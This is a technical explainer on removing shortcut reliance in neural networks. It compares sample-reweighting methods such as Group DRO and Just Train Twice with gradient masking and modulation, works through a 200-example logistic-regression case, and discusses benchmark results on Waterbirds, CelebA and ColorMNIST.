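# Reweighting Samples versus Modulating Gradients to Remove Shortcut Reliance in Neural Networks

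## How networks come to rely on shortcuts, and two places to intervene

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to base its predictions on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Such a feature is called a shortcut, while a core feature predicts the label in all the conditions in which people mean to use the network. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow is somewhere else. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grassland, so detecting grass worked nearly as well as detecting cows. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied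 heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Shortcut reliance goes by several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They note that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. The problem also occurs in recent language-model agents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents that then ran web searches on mathematics problems because of an irrelevant tag in the prompt.

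Two families of remedies for shortcut reliance act at different places in training. Sample reweighting changes how much each training example counts. Gradient modulation leaves the examples unchanged and alters the gradient, which determines each update to the network, where it passes through chosen internal features. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) similarly distinguishes data-centric from model-centric techniques, but its model-centric category also includes repairs made after training.

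### Ordinary training

A network has many adjustable parameters, written together as θ. For each training example i, a loss ℓ_i measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, with every example counting equally. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the gradient of the average loss (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest) and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

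θ ← θ − η · (1/n) · Σ_i ∂ℓ_i/∂θ

Here n is the number of examples, and the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), which gives a noisy estimate of the same sum.

This rule does not distinguish a feature that predicts the label for a good reason from one that predicts it because of how the data happened to be collected. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs and the network can classify 80% correctly from the animal, relying on the background lowers the average loss more. Learning speed can also favor the shortcut, since the network may learn a simple shortcut before a more complicated core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small two-layer network.

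More training data of the same kind would not rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. All three rules score well on any test image drawn the same way, so the training set contains no evidence about which one the designers wanted. Every remedy therefore has to add information or an assumption from outside the training set.

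### What an average hides

Reliance on a shortcut is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each group. A group is the set of examples with the same label and shortcut value. Two labels and two shortcut values give four groups, such as cows on grass, cows off grass, other animals on grass and other animals off grass. A conflicting example is a training example on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a cow on a beach. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

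Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the data. A model that gets every member of a group wrong therefore loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy if that group makes up 1% of the data. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test sets often contain the same correlation as the training set, so a model that depends on a shortcut can pass every standard check and then fail in use. For this reason, the other common measure is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data where the link between shortcut and label differs from the one in training.

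### Three datasets

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three image datasets. They differ in ways that affect how to read the results.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the shortcut is the background. In training, 95% of each type appears on its matching background, so the 4,795 images include 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type appears equally often on land and on water. However, the average accuracy they report for Waterbirds weights each combination of bird type and background by its share of the training set, so it describes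 performance on the training mix.

Their ERM network, trained to convergence, reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. A rule based only on the background would score about 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. So the network had learned a good deal about birds, but the background still caused it to misclassify two in five cases in the worst group.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) released CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. *Facial Attributes* (2018) describes it as having more than 200,000 images, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Researchers studying shortcuts usually use hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the shortcut. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

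Being male strongly predicts not being blond, since about 98% of the men are not blond, but being female does not predict being blond. Women without blond hair outnumber blond women by about three to one, and a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. The shortcut lowers accuracy almost entirely on blond men, where the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 41.1%, against an average of 94.8%. That average is less impressive than it looks, since always answering "not blond" would score about 85%. The worst-group accuracy is also imprecise. The CelebA test split that Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) tabulate in *Shortcut Invariance* contains 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about three points, and worst-group differences of a point or two between methods on this dataset mean little.

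ColorMNIST is a synthetic dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They built it from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The label starts as 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flips at random in a quarter of cases, so a model that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is then coloured red or green, and in the training sets the colour matches the final label more often than the digit does. The original has two training sets, in which colour disagrees with the label in 20% and 10% of images, and a test set in which it disagrees in 90%. Pal and colleagues use a single training set, with 10% disagreement.

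The random flips make colour the better predictor in training, and the reversal at test time makes dependence on it obvious. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A network given only greyscale versions of the images, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

### One update, two multipliers

Between the input and the answer, a network computes an internal representation, a list of numbers z. A latent factor is a coordinate of that representation, or a direction in it, that stands for one property of the input, such as the colour of a digit. Write z_j for the value of factor j. If the loss depends on the parameters θ by way of these factors, the chain rule of calculus splits each example's gradient into one term per factor. Attach a multiplier to each example and another to each factor, and the update becomes

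θ ← θ − η · Σ_i Σ_j w_i · m_j · (∂ℓ_i/∂z_j) · (∂z_j/∂θ)

The term ∂ℓ_i/∂z_j measures how much the loss on example i would change if factor j changed slightly. The term ∂z_j/∂θ measures how the parameters control that factor. ERM is the case in which every w_i equals 1/n and every m_j equals 1. (θ here means the parameters that produce z. Those of the classifier that reads z have their own gradients, which w_i scales in the same way.)

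Sample reweighting changes w_i. A common choice makes the weight inversely proportional to the size of the example's group, so that the 56 waterbirds on land carry as much total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Drawing examples at unequal rates has the same effect on average. Weights can also come from a second model. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, first train a deliberately weak network and set w_i to one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. Images that even the weak network classifies confidently and correctly therefore get little weight. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) inspects each example's gradient for signs of shortcut use and lowers the weight of suspect examples. This is a borderline case, but it counts as reweighting because the method uses gradients to set w_i.

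Gradient modulation changes m_j. Setting m_j to 0 masks the factor, so that no example can adjust the parameters through it, and a value between 0 and 1 slows that learning. Reversal instead trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut from the representation, and flips the sign of the gradient of that classifier's loss before it reaches the layers below. Those layers then change to make the shortcut harder to recover. The adversarial method in Müller and Berens's benchmark works this way.

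A penalty on sensitivity is also a form of modulation, although it does not multiply anything by m_j. The penalty adds to the loss a term that grows with the derivative of the network's output with respect to the shortcut factor. The gradient of that term enters every update and opposes growing dependence on the factor. Pal and colleagues get this effect indirectly, by adding noise to selected latent factors during training.

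Both multipliers are special cases of the method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which attaches a separate multiplier to every pair of a training example and a connection in the network's computation. The multipliers apply only in the backward pass, so they don't change the network's output for a given input and given parameters. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives ordinary training. If the multipliers depend only on the example, the result is reweighting, and if they depend only on the connection, it is modulation by m_j.

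Weighting a photograph of a waterbird in a forest scales everything the network learns from it, about both the bird and the forest, so reweighting cannot isolate the bird within that image. It relies on the forest in this image to offset the forests behind landbirds in others. Masking, by contrast, treats all examples alike and depends on the shortcut having its own factor. If one coordinate mixes bird and background, masking it removes some information about both.

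### Two hundred examples

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how the two repairs work. It reduces a dataset like ColorMNIST to two yes-or-no features, similar to the "Two-Bit" version of that task in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021).

There are 200 training examples, half with label y = +1 and half with label y = −1. The shortcut s and the core feature c also take the values +1 and −1. The shortcut agrees with the label in 190 examples. The core feature agrees with the label in 80% of those 190 and in 80% of the other 10.

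| | c agrees with label | c disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s agrees with label | 152 | 38 | 190 |
| s disagrees (conflicting) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

With the labels and the conflicting examples split evenly, the four groups have 95, 95, 5 and 5 members.

The model is logistic regression trained by gradient descent. It computes a score f = a·s + b·c, treats f as the log-odds that the label is +1, and predicts the sign of f. The two latent factors are z_s = a·s and z_c = b·c, and training learns a and b. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y·f)).

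**What ERM finds.** The core feature is equally reliable in both rows of the table, so the two features supply independent evidence about the label and their log-odds add. The shortcut is right 190 times for every 10 it is wrong, which is odds of 19 to 1. The core feature is right 160 times for every 40, or 4 to 1. The average loss is lowest at

f = s·ln 19 + c·ln 4 ≈ 2.94·s + 1.39·c

The shortcut has the larger coefficient, so it decides the prediction whenever the features disagree. The model is right on all 190 examples where s agrees with the label and wrong on all 10 where it conflicts. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

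Favoring the shortcut is the correct solution under ERM's objective, because the shortcut is right in 38 of the 46 examples where the features disagree. For the same reason, it is the better choice for predicting new data from the same source.

At the first training step, a = b = 0 and the model gives each label probability ½. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is then −y·s/2, which is −½ if the shortcut agrees with the label and +½ if it does not. We call the negative of the average gradient the pull on a coefficient, because training moves the coefficient in that direction.

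Pull on s: ½ · (190 − 10)/200 = 0.45

Pull on c: ½ · (160 − 40)/200 = 0.30

Both coefficients grow, and the shortcut's grows faster from the start.

**Reweighting** gives each conflicting example a weight of 19 and leaves the others at 1. The 10 conflicting examples then have a total weight of 190, the same as all the other examples combined.

Pull on s: ½ · (190 − 190)/380 = 0

Pull on c: ½ · (304 − 76)/380 = 0.30

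The pull on s also stays at zero as b grows, because c is right equally often in both rows, so the two sides keep cancelling. Training ends at a = 0 and b = ln 4.

**Masking** leaves all the weights equal and sets the multiplier on the shortcut factor to zero, so the coefficient a stays at its starting value of 0. The pull on c is 0.30 as before, and b rises to ln 4.

Both procedures end with f = c·ln 4, which is correct on 80% of the examples in every group (76 of 95 in each large group and 4 of 5 in each small one).

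Neither repair has to be so exact. With a weight of w on the conflicting examples, the shortcut's coefficient settles at ln(19/w), so predictions follow the core feature for any w between 4.75 and 76. Above 76, the model follows the shortcut in reverse, getting the conflicting examples right and all the others wrong. A sensitivity penalty also has a threshold. The derivative of f with respect to s is a, so the natural penalty is λ·a². Any λ above about 0.07 keeps a below b, so the core feature determines the predictions even though a never reaches zero.

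Masking would not repair a model that ERM has already trained. It would freeze the coefficient a at ln 19, whereas reweighting or a strong enough penalty would still reduce it.

The two families can reach the same classifier, and here they agree to the last decimal, so the end result gives no reason to prefer either. But the example makes the task easy for both. It assumes that there are conflicting examples to weight, and that someone knows either which ten examples conflict or which factor is the shortcut. Its model is also too simple to memorise the data, since any a and b that fit the 152 examples on which both features are right must fail on the 2 on which both are wrong. Any case for preferring one family must rest on what happens when some of these conditions fail.

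Removing the shortcut also lowers average accuracy on the training distribution, from 95% to 80%, because the repaired model gains the 8 conflicting examples on which c is right and loses the 38 on which only s was right. Either method would cause this drop, because any classifier that ignores s loses the accuracy s provided on data like the training set. In return, the repaired model's accuracy stays at 80% if the shortcut later weakens or reverses. The greyscale network on ColorMNIST showed a similar tradeoff on real images, losing about 14 points of accuracy in training but scoring 73.0% at test, where ERM scored 17.1%.

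How much accuracy a network loses by ignoring the shortcut depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. In this example and in ColorMNIST, that feature is unreliable by design. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird, so a network that could identify every bird correctly would lose no accuracy by ignoring the background.

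## The case for reweighting examples

People who favour sample reweighting attribute shortcut reliance to the training data. In their view, a network that relies on the shortcut has learned what ERM trained it to learn, so they correct the training distribution and then train as usual, without having to find where the network stores the shortcut. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, argue that the standard training objective includes the probability of a label given the shortcut value, because that probability helps determine which examples appear in the sample, and that a network trained on this objective learns the correlation.

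Some arguments for reweighting are practical. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* that their version needs no change to the network's architecture. It also needs no representation that separates the shortcut from the core feature, which they say is hard to obtain in complex scenes.

### Importance weights

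Suppose an example has probability p in the training distribution and q in the conditions where people will use the model. If each example's loss ℓ is multiplied by q/p, the expected loss over the training distribution becomes

E_p[(q/p) · ℓ] = Σ p · (q/p) · ℓ = Σ q · ℓ = E_q[ℓ]

The weighted average loss on a training sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, so its average over repeated samples equals that loss. The ratio q/p is called the importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the proof for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The cancellation works for any p and q, as long as p is positive wherever q is.

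With a shortcut, the frequency with which each label y occurs with each shortcut value s changes between training and use. If the examples in each group, meaning those with the same y and s, are distributed the same way in both, only the group sizes change. The importance weight then depends only on the group and equals q(y, s)/p(y, s).

A reasonable target is a distribution in which the shortcut carries no information about the label. Keep the shortcut values as common as they were in training, and make each of the K labels equally likely at every shortcut value. Then q(y, s) = p(s)/K. Since p(y, s) = p(s) · p(y | s), the ratio is

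w = 1 / (K · p(y | s))

The constant K only rescales the loss, so it can be dropped. The weight is then 1/p(label | shortcut), which is the one Do and colleagues derive. In the two hundred examples of the previous section, the label agrees with the shortcut 95% of the time, so the weight is 1/0.95 for examples where they agree and 1/0.05 for examples where they disagree. The ratio of the two is 19, the weight that brought the shortcut's coefficient to zero.

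On Waterbirds, 56 of the 3,554 training images with a land background show a waterbird, so each of these 56 images gets a weight of about 63, while each image of a landbird on land gets 1.02. The two land groups then have equal total weight, as do the two water groups, but land images still count nearly three times as much as water images overall. Weights inversely proportional to group size give all four groups equal total weight. Both weightings remove the correlation between background and bird type. They estimate the loss for different mixes of backgrounds, but worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix.

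Do and colleagues connect this weight to inverse probability weighting, a standard tool of causal inference. If doctors mostly gave a drug to the sickest patients, directly comparing treated and untreated patients would be misleading, so a statistician divides each patient's contribution by the probability that someone equally sick would receive the same treatment. Here, the core feature corresponds to the treatment, the shortcut to the sickness, and the label to the outcome. Do and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the loss of a classifier that predicts the label from an intervention on the core feature. The two losses are equal when the classifier's prediction does not vary with the shortcut.

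### When the groups are known

If every training example has a recorded shortcut value, the simplest remedy is to balance the groups, either by weighting the losses or by drawing each group equally often. Do and colleagues got better results from weighting losses, because drawing the same few examples repeatedly makes the data less varied. Sagawa and colleagues instead drew each group equally often, citing an earlier comparison that favoured this method.

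Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data until every group is the same size as the smallest. This shrinks Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224, and CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, changes the weights during training. Balancing makes groups count equally, but some groups are harder to fit than others, and a network can still do badly on those. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group g, computes the loss ℓ, and updates

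q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ), then divides every group's weight by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∂ℓ/∂θ

Here η_q and η_θ are the step sizes for the group weights and the network's parameters. With η_q = 0.1, the weight of a group whose loss stays at 2 grows by a factor of about 1.22 per update relative to the weight of a group with zero loss, and by a factor of about 7.4 after each group has been updated ten times. As the network improves on the hard group, that group's weight stops growing relative to the others.

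Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with bounded values and gradients, the expected error of their algorithm after t steps is O(t^(−1/2)), so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. This error is the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the lowest possible worst-group loss. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them, but Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm behaves well there in practice.

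When the loss is convex, the Group DRO solution always also minimizes the loss under some fixed weighting. On the two hundred examples, that weighting is the balanced one, because its solution has equal loss in every group and changing either coefficient raises the loss of at least one group. Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

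Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, against 88.0% and 83.3% for balanced sampling, which draws the groups equally often. The gap was much larger on MultiNLI, where Group DRO scored 77.7% and balanced sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. In this dataset of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. Networks also tend to generalise worse on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% in networks with a strong penalty on large parameters.

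Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of this machinery was necessary. They gave each method the same budget of 50 random hyperparameter settings per dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose between them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model classifies online comments as toxic or not and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic identity. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

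| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balancing classes only, by sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Balancing groups, by sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Balancing groups, by subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Averaged over the other three datasets, it scores 81.3%, the same as balanced sampling and slightly less than subsampling, at 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because few of its examples contain negation words. This would make the shortcut mild, so balancing would lose more by giving up useful data than it gains, whereas Group DRO can adjust its weights less severely. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the group sizes,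 since only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the listed negation words.

Subsampling does surprisingly well for a method that discards more than 95% of Waterbirds. It was also the fastest, at a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for Group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) partly explains why subsampling does well. It proves that for a maximum-margin linear classifier, cutting the groups to equal size can lower worst-group error when the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Such a classifier depends on the examples nearest its boundary, and a larger group contains more extreme examples.

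In the ERM row, a well-tuned network scored 79.7% in the worst group of CelebA, whereas the one Sagawa and colleagues tuned had scored 47.8%. Much of a method's apparent benefit in the older results can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the network they compared it with. The results also depend partly on strong regularisation or early stopping, since example weights tend to lose their effect once a network fits all its training data.

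### When the groups are unknown

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive, and the labels often don't exist. But a network that relies on the shortcut tends to get examples that conflict with it wrong, so its errors can be used in place of the missing labels. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain such a network and how they turn its errors into example weights.

**Language tasks.** In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) assumed that researchers know what the shortcut is. They trained a simple "bias-only" model on the shortcut features alone, such as the type of question without the picture. As a baseline, they weighted each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gave to the correct label, a formula that Dagaev and colleagues later used. Their main result, a gain of 12 points on a visual question-answering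 test, came from a different technique, training the main model in combination with the bias-only model.

Clark and colleagues also found a case where reweighting performed poorly. They added a token to sentence pairs with three possible labels. The token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so a model could use it to rule out one label. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about one half on almost every example, so the weights were nearly uniform. Clark and colleagues concluded that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the shortcut.

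The formula 1 − p is also part of the problem. If the labels are balanced, two labels have probability 0.485 given each token, and the third has probability 0.03. The importance weight 1/p would count the rare examples about 16 times as much as the others, but 1 − p counts them less than twice as much. With only two labels, the two formulas give the same ratio at each shortcut value, which is why 1 − p would have worked on the two hundred examples.

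*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption that anyone knows the shortcut. It relied on the observation that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. The experiments used a version of Colored MNIST that pairs each of the ten digits with its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed the pairing, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% when the training data had no such correlation. A network trained to name the colour instead scored almost 100% in both cases. When the shortcut was the easier feature, the loss fell quickly on aligned examples (those where the shortcut points to the right label) and only later on conflicting ones.

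The method trains two networks side by side. It deliberately biases one by training it with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and k is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss, −ln p, multiplied by p^k. With k = 0.7, an example to which the network gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one at 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on examples that are already easy for the network, which early on are those the shortcut classifies correctly.

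The second network trains with a weight on each example that Nam and colleagues call its relative difficulty:

w = ℓ_biased / (ℓ_biased + ℓ_second)

Both losses here are ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives that label 0.05, as it might on a conflicting example, the weight is 0.81. If it gives 0.99, as on an aligned example, the weight is 0.014.

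With 99.5% of the training images aligned, the method raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35.3% to 63.4%. Its success depended on deliberately biasing the first network. With 99% aligned, the full method scored 74.0%, but it scored only 49.9%, no better than ERM, when the first network was trained on the ordinary loss. A network trained that way also learns some of the core feature, so its errors are a less reliable guide to which examples conflict.

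Do and colleagues estimate the importance weight itself by training a biased classifier with the same generalised loss, treating its probability for the recorded label as an estimate of p(label | shortcut), and inverting that estimate. Because a very small probability would produce a very large weight, they cap the weights, rescale them so that the largest is 10, and phase them in from equal values.

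*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplified the idea. The method trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, lists the training examples that network gets wrong, and then trains a final network on data in which each listed example appears several times. Training of the first network has to stop early because it would eventually fit every example and leave no errors to list. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the method closed on average 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 72.6% to 86.7%. It used group labels only to tune its settings on validation data.

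When Idrissi and colleagues reran the method, they found a far smaller benefit than originally reported: it averaged 74.1%, against 73.5% for ERM. On Waterbirds, the method scored 85.6%, close to the original result, but its advantage nearly disappeared because their ERM network did better than the original one, scoring 85.5%. On CelebA, the method scored below ERM, though with a standard deviation of nearly eight points. On CivilComments, it kept a clear advantage.

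The list of errors is also a poor guide to which examples conflict with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The enrichment figures reported for each group imply that about 53% of the list was waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance, because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images and an ordinary network tends to misclassify them.

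Those images are useful anyway. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, whereas swapping every listed image for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. So accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the list and hardly at all on which images represent them. At least on Waterbirds, the method is partly balancing the labels, which can be done without a first network. Idrissi and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since balancing classes alone averaged 76.2%, two points more than Just Train Twice.

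### Weights from gradients and training histories

Later methods try to improve on a single list of errors. In *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) first train a biased network with generalised cross-entropy. They then compute the loss gradient for each example and continue training, drawing examples with probability proportional to the size of that gradient. To save computation, they use only the gradient for the final layer. Its size is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, multiplied by the size of the features entering that layer. The method therefore still weights examples by error, but also by the strength of their features. It uses the gradient only to set how often an example appears, and does not treat any factor inside the network differently from the others.

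On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples, Ahn and colleagues raised accuracy from 60.9% to 96.9%. They also built a harder dataset in which seven other attributes, such as letters, clothing and their colours, each predict the digit. When each attribute conflicted with the digit in 10% of images, their method scored 61.4%, and none of the four alternatives, including ERM, exceeded 26%. The gains on photographs were smaller. On photographs of human actions, where the location is the shortcut, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.4%.

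Scores on Colored MNIST aren't comparable between papers. With 0.5% conflicting examples, ERM scored 35.3% in Nam and colleagues' experiments, 60.9% in Ahn and colleagues' and 80.2% in Do and colleagues'. Learning from Failure scored 63.4%, 91.4% and 93.4% in the same three papers. The networks and training procedures differed, and Ahn and colleagues also randomly altered the training images, including their colours, which could by itself make colour a less reliable shortcut. No way of scoring examples was best throughout Do and colleagues' comparison. Gradient-based weights did best on Colored MNIST. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of image damage predicts the object, either Learning from Failure or their own estimate of 1/p did best, depending on the share of conflicting examples.

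Zhao and colleagues noticed that fixed weights helped on Colored MNIST for the first few epochs and then became less effective. The network soon memorised the few conflicting examples, so their gradients shrank and the aligned examples dominated the updates again. Their method instead recomputes the weight on the aligned examples at every step, as the sum of 1 − p over the conflicting examples in the batch divided by the same sum over the aligned ones. This makes both sets contribute equally to the update.

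Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, return to subsampling without group labels. They argue that a single difficulty score mostly measures the shortcut. For example, a common bird on an unusual background is scored as harder than a rare bird on a usual one. They therefore compute two scores.

1. They train a shortcut network, raising the weight of the examples with the lowest loss after each epoch so that it relies more and more on the shortcut.
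2. They freeze that network and train another whose output they combine with the frozen one's log-probabilities. The new network gains little from relearning the shortcut, so training pushes it towards the core feature.
3. For each example they average the loss over the epochs of training, once for each network. Earlier work had linked this running loss to memorisation, the degree to which a network's answer on an example depends on having trained on it.
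4. They group the examples by their loss under the shortcut network and fill the selection first from the high-loss group, which should contain the conflicting examples. Any remaining places go to low-loss examples, spread over the range of core-feature difficulty when the selection is small.

They keep 10% of the data and train an ordinary network on it, with the labels balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. The middle column shows the result of training on a random 10% balanced by group, which, unlike their method, requires group labels.

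| Dataset | All data, labels balanced | Random 10%, groups balanced | Fazla and Hashemi, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the selection, since a random balanced selection does about as well. On the other two datasets, the choice of examples appears to matter too, although results for the balanced selection on coloured digits had a standard deviation of nearly 14 points. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The small selection saves computation only if people reuse it, because finding it requires training two networks on the full data.

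### The price in effective data

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier. If the losses are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

examples, a quantity that statisticians call the effective sample size. With equal weights it is simply the number of examples. Among the two hundred examples, 190 have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 19, so

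n_eff = (190 + 190)² / (190 · 1² + 10 · 19²) = 144,400 / 3,800 = 38

The weighting reduces the dataset's effective size by four-fifths, and the standard error of the estimated loss is about 2.3 times what it would be with 200 equally weighted examples. This is because ten examples supply half the total weight, so any peculiarity they share also gets half the weight. The estimate is still unbiased, but that means only that it is correct on average across samples, and a training run uses just one. Kimura and Hino likewise describe importance-weighted training as numerically unstable when samples are small.

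Subsampling gives a smaller effective sample size than reweighting. It would cut each of the four groups to five examples, leaving 20. On Waterbirds, weights inversely proportional to group size give an effective sample size of about 650, against 224 for subsampling. Yet subsampling scored slightly higher on that dataset in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, so effective sample size alone does not determine how well a deep network performs.

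Weaker weights reduce the noise but add some bias. One method in Kimura and Hino's survey raises the importance weight to a power between 0 and 1. For the two hundred examples, a power of 0.5 gives each conflicting example 4.4 times the weight of the others, and the effective sample size is 144. Predictions begin to follow the core feature at a weight of 4.75, so at 4.4 they still follow the shortcut. A power of 0.6 gives a weight of about 5.8, which is enough, and an effective sample size of about 116. In this case, a modest amount of bias doesn't reduce accuracy, and the effective sample size triples compared with full weights. On real data nobody knows the threshold in advance, so people have to tune the power.

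### Mislabelled examples

An example with the wrong label looks much like a conflicting one, because in both cases the shortcut points away from the recorded label and a biased network's prediction doesn't match it. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of conflicting examples to that of noisy labels. They bias their first network with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that researchers first proposed so that networks would fit clean examples quickly and mislabelled ones slowly, according to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022). Researchers who work on label noise distrust hard examples, whereas error-based reweighting gives them more influence.

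Even rare label errors can do a lot of harm. Suppose that 5% of the labels in the two hundred examples are wrong at random. On average, 9.5 of the 190 aligned examples then appear to conflict with the shortcut, as do 9.5 of the 10 that really conflict, so half of the examples that receive extra weight are mislabelled. The core feature matches the recorded label in 80% of the correctly labelled conflicting examples but only 20% of the mislabelled ones, so their effects on its coefficient cancel. If the weights again balance the two sides of the shortcut, the initial pull on the core feature is 0.15, compared with 0.30 with clean labels. Under ERM, the same noise would reduce the pull only to 0.27.

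Recording the shortcut value for every example would not solve this, because a group also depends on the recorded label, and the mislabelled examples would still land in the small groups. (The random flips in ColorMNIST do less damage of this kind, because the colour usually agrees with the flipped label too.)

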